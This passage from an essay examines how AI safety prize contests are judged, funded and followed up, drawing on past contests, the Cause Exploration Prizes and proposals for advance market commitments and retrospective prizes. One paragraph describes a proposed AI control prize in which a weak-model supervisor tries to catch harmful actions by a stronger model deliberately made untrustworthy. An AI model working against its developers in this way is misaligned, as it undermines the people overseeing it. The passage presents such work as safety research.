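Averaging judges' scores can produce the wrong winner. Suppose three judges give an unusual essay 9, 9 and 3, and give a solid but familiar one 7.5 each. The unusual essay averages 7 and loses, although two of the three judges thought it much better. For a funder looking for new considerations, strong disagreement among judges may be a reason to reread an essay. One remedy is to let each judge award a small prize alone. This would give people with unusual ideas a reason to enter, because they would need to convince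 only one judge.

### Blind review and conflicts of interest

Gebauer wanted double-blind review, in which judges do not know who wrote an entry and entrants do not know who is judging it. This conflicts with other parts of his plan. He wanted to attract people by naming prestigious judges, so he could hide only which judge read each entry. He also wanted to give prizes for recently published work, whose authors a judge could find with a quick search.

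Blind review is difficult in a small field. Anyone who followed alignment research in 2018 would have recognised Vanessa Kosoy's essay on her own research agenda. Hiding names is most useful for the first sorting, when a tired reader might give a famous author the benefit of the doubt and reject an unknown one. Open Philanthropy removed names at that stage. Anonymity can also reassure senior researchers who fear losing in public, if the organiser promises never to name them without their permission.

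Filtering out conflicts of interest, as Gebauer suggested, is also harder in a small field. A judge who has never worked with any of the entrants may not know the subject well enough. The usual solution is for judges to step aside from entries by colleagues, students and close friends, and for the organiser to disclose any remaining connections. AI safety contests have handled the clearest cases well. ARC refused to pay a member of its own board, and AI Alignment Awards gave nothing to an adviser who had co-written a winning paper.

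Conflicts of belief are harder to handle. A judge who has spent years defending a position may honestly find every objection to it weak. The Future Fund paid for an outside panel partly for this reason. A cheaper safeguard is to have someone who disagrees with the judge score the same entries, and to ask both to explain their scores.

### Writing for the panel

Entrants who know who the judges are can read their published work and write something the judges will like. Open Philanthropy kept its panel anonymous to prevent this, but entrants had to guess which of Open Philanthropy's arguments the judges doubted.

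Studying the judges is useful when it helps an entrant find an error in the judges' reasoning, but harmful when the entrant just rewords their opinions. Secrecy rules cannot separate these two uses, but scoring criteria can, by requiring judges to record what they believed before reading an essay and what the essay changed. An essay that merely agrees with them will then score badly. Brad Saad published such a comparison after judging the wisdom competition, although it was not part of the scoring.

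This test rewards an essay for changing a judge's mind, even if the change is away from the truth. A confident, one-sided essay may change more minds than a careful one. Organisers could reduce this problem by showing each likely winner to a critic before the final decision, then asking the judges whether they still find it convincing. At perhaps two hours for each of six finalists, this would add little to the hundreds of hours that Gebauer's judging could have taken.

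## What happens after the prizes are paid

A winning entry matters only if somebody builds or acts on it. The organiser can help by publishing it with the judges' reasons, so that readers learn which arguments persuaded people who had also read the competing entries. Judges can criticise the entry and give the author time to revise it. A funder can pay the author to continue the work, or someone can hire them. The idea has the most direct effect when an organisation with the power to act on it, such as a grantmaker, an AI company or a government agency, adopts it.

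Publishing the winning ideas takes little effort, but it leaves most of the work of carrying them out to other people. Kevin Starr complained in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Dump the Prizes* (2013) that even if an open call produces good ideas, "there is no implementation fairy out there" to carry them out. In *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans*, Peter Gebauer planned to go somewhat further than publishing. He wanted the judges' feedback to help refine and combine the best parts of the winning plans, and his largest budget included a retreat where the winners could keep working on them. But he described no arrangement with an AI company or government to consider the result.

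Past contests provided these routes unevenly. The wisdom and philosophy competition gave the fullest reasons and let winners revise their essays before publication. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained how each strategy in its Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest could fail, but seems to have made little use of the winning ideas. Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize could revise between rounds, and other researchers later used the winning tasks. None of these organisers seems to have promised winners money to continue their work. ARC and Dwarkesh Patel were both looking for people to hire, but neither seems to have published how many entrants they hired. Open Philanthropy did not name any grant that its AI Worldviews Contest had changed, and nobody seems to have recorded whether policymakers used any arguments from the AI Safety Arguments Competition.

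### Arranging a buyer in advance

Government agencies have more experience of putting winning entries to use, because they often run contests for things they want to buy. In *Federal Prize Competitions*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Crawford and Wulkan (2021) examined 814 competitions that US agencies held between 2010 and 2020. The competitions offered about $243 million in total, and 202 asked for ideas. Crawford and Wulkan recommend that before a contest begins, organisers plan a quick way to buy promising entries or put them to wider use.

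An agency normally has to advertise a purchase and compare offers against set criteria before signing a contract. If it designs the prize contest to meet those requirements, it can buy the winning product without repeating the process. Entrants then have a reason to build something the agency can use, since the contract may be worth far more than the prize.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $9 million on prizes for its Cyber Grand Challenge, and the contracts that followed were worth nearly six times as much. The agency wanted programs that could find and repair security flaws without human help. From over a hundred applications, it chose seven finalists through three qualifying events and gave each $750,000 to build a system. In August 2016 the systems attacked and defended software on a closed network for nearly twelve hours. The winner, Mayhem, earned its team $2 million.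 The Defense Department's technology accelerator then gave the team $8 million to turn Mayhem into a product, and in 2020 the department awarded a $45 million contract to deploy it on several military networks.

Mayhem is an unusually good result, and its makers built on years of earlier research. Crawford and Wulkan's examples show that a path to purchase can work, but not how often it does. The sums can also be much smaller. In 2020 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, offered $20,000 for software that could find unacceptable terms in licence agreements. Its staff had been taking one to two weeks to review and negotiate each agreement. The contest produced three solutions that the agency could license.

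Agencies have also withheld part of a prize until the winner put the idea into practice. The Environmental Protection Agency awarded two prizes of $40,000 for new ways of using data from air quality sensors. Each winner received half at once and the rest a year later, after implementing the project.

Nobody can buy a plan for surviving the arrival of AGI the way the military bought Mayhem, but an organiser could arrange something similar, for example by reserving money to investigate the winning idea or by asking an AI company to promise a written response. The organiser could also hold back part of the prize until the author has presented the idea to people who might use it. That payment should depend on work the author can do, because an author cannot make a company or a government act, even with an excellent essay.

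### The Cause Exploration Prizes

In 2022 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest and could itself act on the entries. Its global health team asked for essays of up to 5,000 words on what new problem it should consider funding. According to the launch notice, *Cause Exploration Prizes*, the team hoped to find new causes, improve its thinking about how to measure impact, and meet people it might work with. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants that year, so a persuasive essay could have affected how a lot of money was spent.

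Chris Smith announced the results in *Cause Exploration Prizes*. Over 150 people or teams made a serious attempt. Ben Stewart won $25,000 for an essay on pesticides and other chemicals that harm the nervous system. Three others won $15,000 each, and twenty received honourable mentions of $500 each. Everyone who made a serious attempt could also claim $200. If they all did, the contest paid out about $110,000.

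The entrants' time probably cost more than that. In the discussion under *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, Erich Grunewald estimated that the 143 entries took two working years in total, with a likely range of 1.2 to 3.6 years. At his average of 27 hours per entry, the prize money came to roughly $27 for each hour of entrants' work. Grunewald called his assumptions off-the-cuff. He wanted to point out that organisers can easily overlook this time because it isn't their own, and was not arguing that the contest had been a mistake.

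Some entrants spent far longer than 27 hours. Two members of a team that won an honourable mention and a $500 prize spent about 220 hours in total. But they had begun the research for another project and could reuse much of the writing, so one of them estimated that skipping the contest would have saved only about 44 hours. If many entrants were in a similar position, Grunewald's figure of two years greatly overstates how much other work the contest displaced.

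Larger competitions can take much more time. In *Dump The Prizes*, Starr (2024) describes a foundation that received 750 applications for a single grant of at least $100 million. He thought each application would take a week of senior staff time, or about 15 years in total for the first round. The applicants were competing for over $6 million per year of work, compared with about $55,000 in the Cause Exploration Prizes, though the winner would have to spend the grant on its programme. The losing essays in Open Philanthropy's contest may also have been more useful to others than the losing grant applications, because anyone could read the essays online.

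Guy Raveh, the reader who valued the contest for its many perspectives, also expected "tons" of the essays to be useful as the effective altruism movement grew, whether or not Open Philanthropy acted on them. Grunewald himself noted that one person hired for two years would have taken two years to finish. Both are reasonable arguments for an open call, but Raveh's was a prediction, and nobody seems to have checked how many of the essays were later used.

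Open Philanthropy said little about what it had gained from the prizes. Smith wrote that the winning entries had helped staff better understand the questions they addressed, but that a prize did not mean staff agreed with the entry or had checked all its claims. In the discussion under Open Philanthropy's *Cause Exploration Prizes*, entrants asked for feedback and for the reasons behind the judges' choices. Smith answered that judges had relied mainly on blind, independent reviews, and that the team lacked the capacity to comment on every entry. One entrant then asked for reasons for only the top four, or even just the winner, and another reader asked what would happen to the ideas. Neither got a public reply.

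Smith had said that the team might publish what it learned. In the next annual review, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Alexander Berger mentioned the prizes in one sentence, saying that Open Philanthropy had awarded them to more than 150 applicants. He gave more detail about the Regranting Challenge, an open call that gave $150 million to programmes at other foundations. He called it a success because all the money had gone to programmes that Open Philanthropy expected to meet its standard for cost-effectiveness, and because the applications were stronger and more varied than expected. Open Philanthropy may have used some of the prize essays in its own research without saying so, but outsiders can't tell.

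The contest did better at finding people. When Stewart entered, he was about to take his final medical exams and had no full-time job or reputation in the effective altruism community. According to his staff profiles at Open Philanthropy and Longview, both titled *Ben Stewart*, he joined Open Philanthropy in September 2023, about a year after winning, and now investigates AI grants for Longview, another funder. Longview's profile mentions the prize, but neither profile says it led to a job. Many of the other prizewinners were fairly new too. One reader looked up 26 of them on the Effective Altruism Forum and found that half had joined in 2021 or later.

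The $200 payments may have helped, since a reader had heard from a couple of people who might not have been able to enter without them. The payments cost about $30,000 in total, which could be good value for an organiser who wants a wide range of perspectives.

Forum readers also predicted the results surprisingly well. Of the ten entries with the most votes on the forum, nine won a main prize or an honourable mention. The judges reviewed the entries blind, so they probably did not just copy the votes. Perhaps a funder could let readers do some of the early sorting. But two of the four main prizes, for essays on sickle cell disease and shareholder activism, went to entries that nobody in a public forecasting tournament had bet on. A funder looking for ideas it had overlooked would not want popularity to decide which essays the judges read.

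### Whether prizes deserve more money

The question became more pressing in 2026, as people who had grown rich at AI companies began to give money away. *Pulling on AI Safety with Money* (2026), a losing entry in Patel's essay contest, argued that nearly all philanthropy is "push" funding, which supports people before they do the work. "Pull" funding, such as prizes, pays for results. The author posted the essay on LessWrong partly because the idea had received so little discussion.

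In July 2026 Oscar Delaney, apparently the same person who was a runner-up in the wisdom competition, made a more detailed case in *AI safety prizes* (Delaney, 2026). He favoured prizes where nobody can predict the winner and judges can easily verify success. He thought the best candidate was hardware for checking how people use AI chips. For example, a device might let a data centre run finished AI models but stop it from training new ones. A funder can specify in advance what such a device must do and what it may cost, then test it.

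Delaney also saw promise in AI control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is working against its developers. Entrants might build a supervisor from a weak model to watch a stronger model deliberately made untrustworthy. They would win if the supervisor caught enough of the stronger model's harmful actions without using too much computing power. Delaney was less sure about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because researchers might abandon a method within a year of someone offering a prize for it.

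He doubted that anyone could specify a solution to alignment well enough for a technical prize. A funder could promise billions to whoever convinces a varied panel that the problem is solved, but he expected progress to come in many small steps that a single final prize would not reward. He thought policy was a poor fit too, because judging a policy idea can be harder than thinking of one. On this view, Gebauer's contest and most of the essay contests were for the wrong kind of work.

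Delaney suggested smaller prizes for partial results, much like the ARC Prize's milestone prizes, and for informative failures. The teams would have to share what they found, to keep rivals from unknowingly repeating their work.

One argument for prizes in *AI safety prizes* is that a donor whose investments are growing quickly can keep the money invested until someone wins, which could easily more than double its value. A reader of the blog version objected that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a prize of £2 million next year is worth no more to an entrant than £1 million today. The objection is sound, and many entrants would discount a late prize even more heavily because they have rent to pay in the meantime.

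Very large prizes also have to attract a lot of work to be worth their cost. In 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours on a rough estimate for an alignment prize. The researcher started from the Millennium Problems, seven mathematical problems with prizes of $1 million each, and guessed that they had drawn 7 million hours of work in about twenty years. An alignment prize one fortieth as attractive would draw 175,000 hours, so a $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 per hour of research. The researcher thought that $100 million might attract nearly as much work, at about $570 per hour. Both figures are far above the $27 per hour of the Cause Exploration Prizes, though a solution to alignment would also be worth far more than an essay. If nobody won, the funder would keep the money, but the researcher warned that this could harm the reputation of a young field.

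Austin Chen, who ran Manifund's essay prize, replied to Delaney in August. He also wanted to see more experiments with prizes, but thought that people who like them underestimate how much work it takes to find entrants. He thought organisers had to approach promising people, make it easy for them to take part, and give them quick feedback, and that this mattered much more than a large prize pool. He had found Open Philanthropy's highly paid essay prizes disappointing, whereas the Astral Codex Ten blog's book review contest was "really good at surfacing good writing and talent". He had become more doubtful about essay prizes in general, although he had liked many of the entries to his own.

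Stewart's account of the Cause Exploration Prizes partly supports Chen. He said he would probably have worked about as hard if each main prize had been $5,000 smaller. If they had been smaller still, he would probably have entered anyway but made less effort. So the money did matter to him, and the three second prizes made his chances look good enough to justify two or three weeks of work.

Chen also recalled, though he was not certain, that ChinaTalk had hired the winner of an essay competition it ran with Manifold, the prediction market he helped build. If he is right, that contest led to a hire, which is what Patel wanted from his own.

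Chen's most ambitious suggestion was a yearly award, a sort of Nobel Prize for AI safety. A trusted panel would choose the best technical research, policy work and community building. Chen expected the prestige to matter more than the money, and thought the award would help outsiders see what the field had achieved. It could also help winners get visas. Chris Leong, another winner in the wisdom competition, replied, "Money can help bootstrap prestige." A large sum might well get a new award noticed, but the award would still need a panel that researchers respect.

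### Paying for use, and paying in hindsight

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if someone makes one that meets the buyer's requirements. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Delaney suggested using one for the devices that would stop data centres from training new models, and Chen thought such commitments were especially promising.

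An ordinary prize can reward an invention that never reaches anyone, and a commitment to buy the finished product fixes this weakness. Suppose a funder has $20 million. If it offers the whole sum for the first working device, it might get one expensive prototype that nobody manufactures. If it instead promises to buy 1,000 devices at $20,000 each, a company must produce all 1,000 to earn the full amount. The company also has a reason to keep the cost of each device down, since it keeps the difference between cost and price.

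Even if a funder promises to buy 1,000 devices, the company still has to pay for development before it sells any, and trust that the funder will still have the money years later. The funder also has to describe the product exactly, which nobody could do for an essay on AI strategy. And the devices are not much use unless the owners of data centres agree to install them. The funder would need to get that agreement, or persuade a government to require it.

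Payment after the fact suits work that nobody can specify in advance. The funder waits until the effects of an idea are visible, then rewards the people responsible. One reader of Delaney's blog proposed a $1 billion version that would reward whoever had done most to make things go well in each of ten years, beginning with 2027. Ten juries, each with $10 million to award, would judge each year's contributions at yearly intervals, the first after one year and the last after ten. Annual payments would rise to $100 million in 2037, when ten juries would sit, and end in 2046.

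The long delay addresses two problems with essay contests. Judges could see who had used an idea, so they would not have to guess whether it will be influential. Authors would also have a reason to keep promoting and improving their ideas after publication. With several juries, one bad panel cannot ruin an author's chances, and a contribution that looks minor in 2028 can still win in 2037.

A jury would still have trouble deciding who deserved the credit, and might favour famous people whose ideas would have spread anyway. Such a prize would also pay for a lot of work that people would have done without it, as readers complained about the AI Alignment Prize. The prospect of such a prize could still change what people choose to work on if they believe the juries will exist and judge sensibly. The reader who proposed the scheme thought its success depended almost entirely on choosing the juries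 and getting them to explain in advance what they would reward.

Few researchers can wait ten years to be paid. Delaney suggested combining push and pull funding, with a grant to cover the researcher's living costs and a later prize to reward success. The grants could be small, leaving most of the money for work that proved useful.
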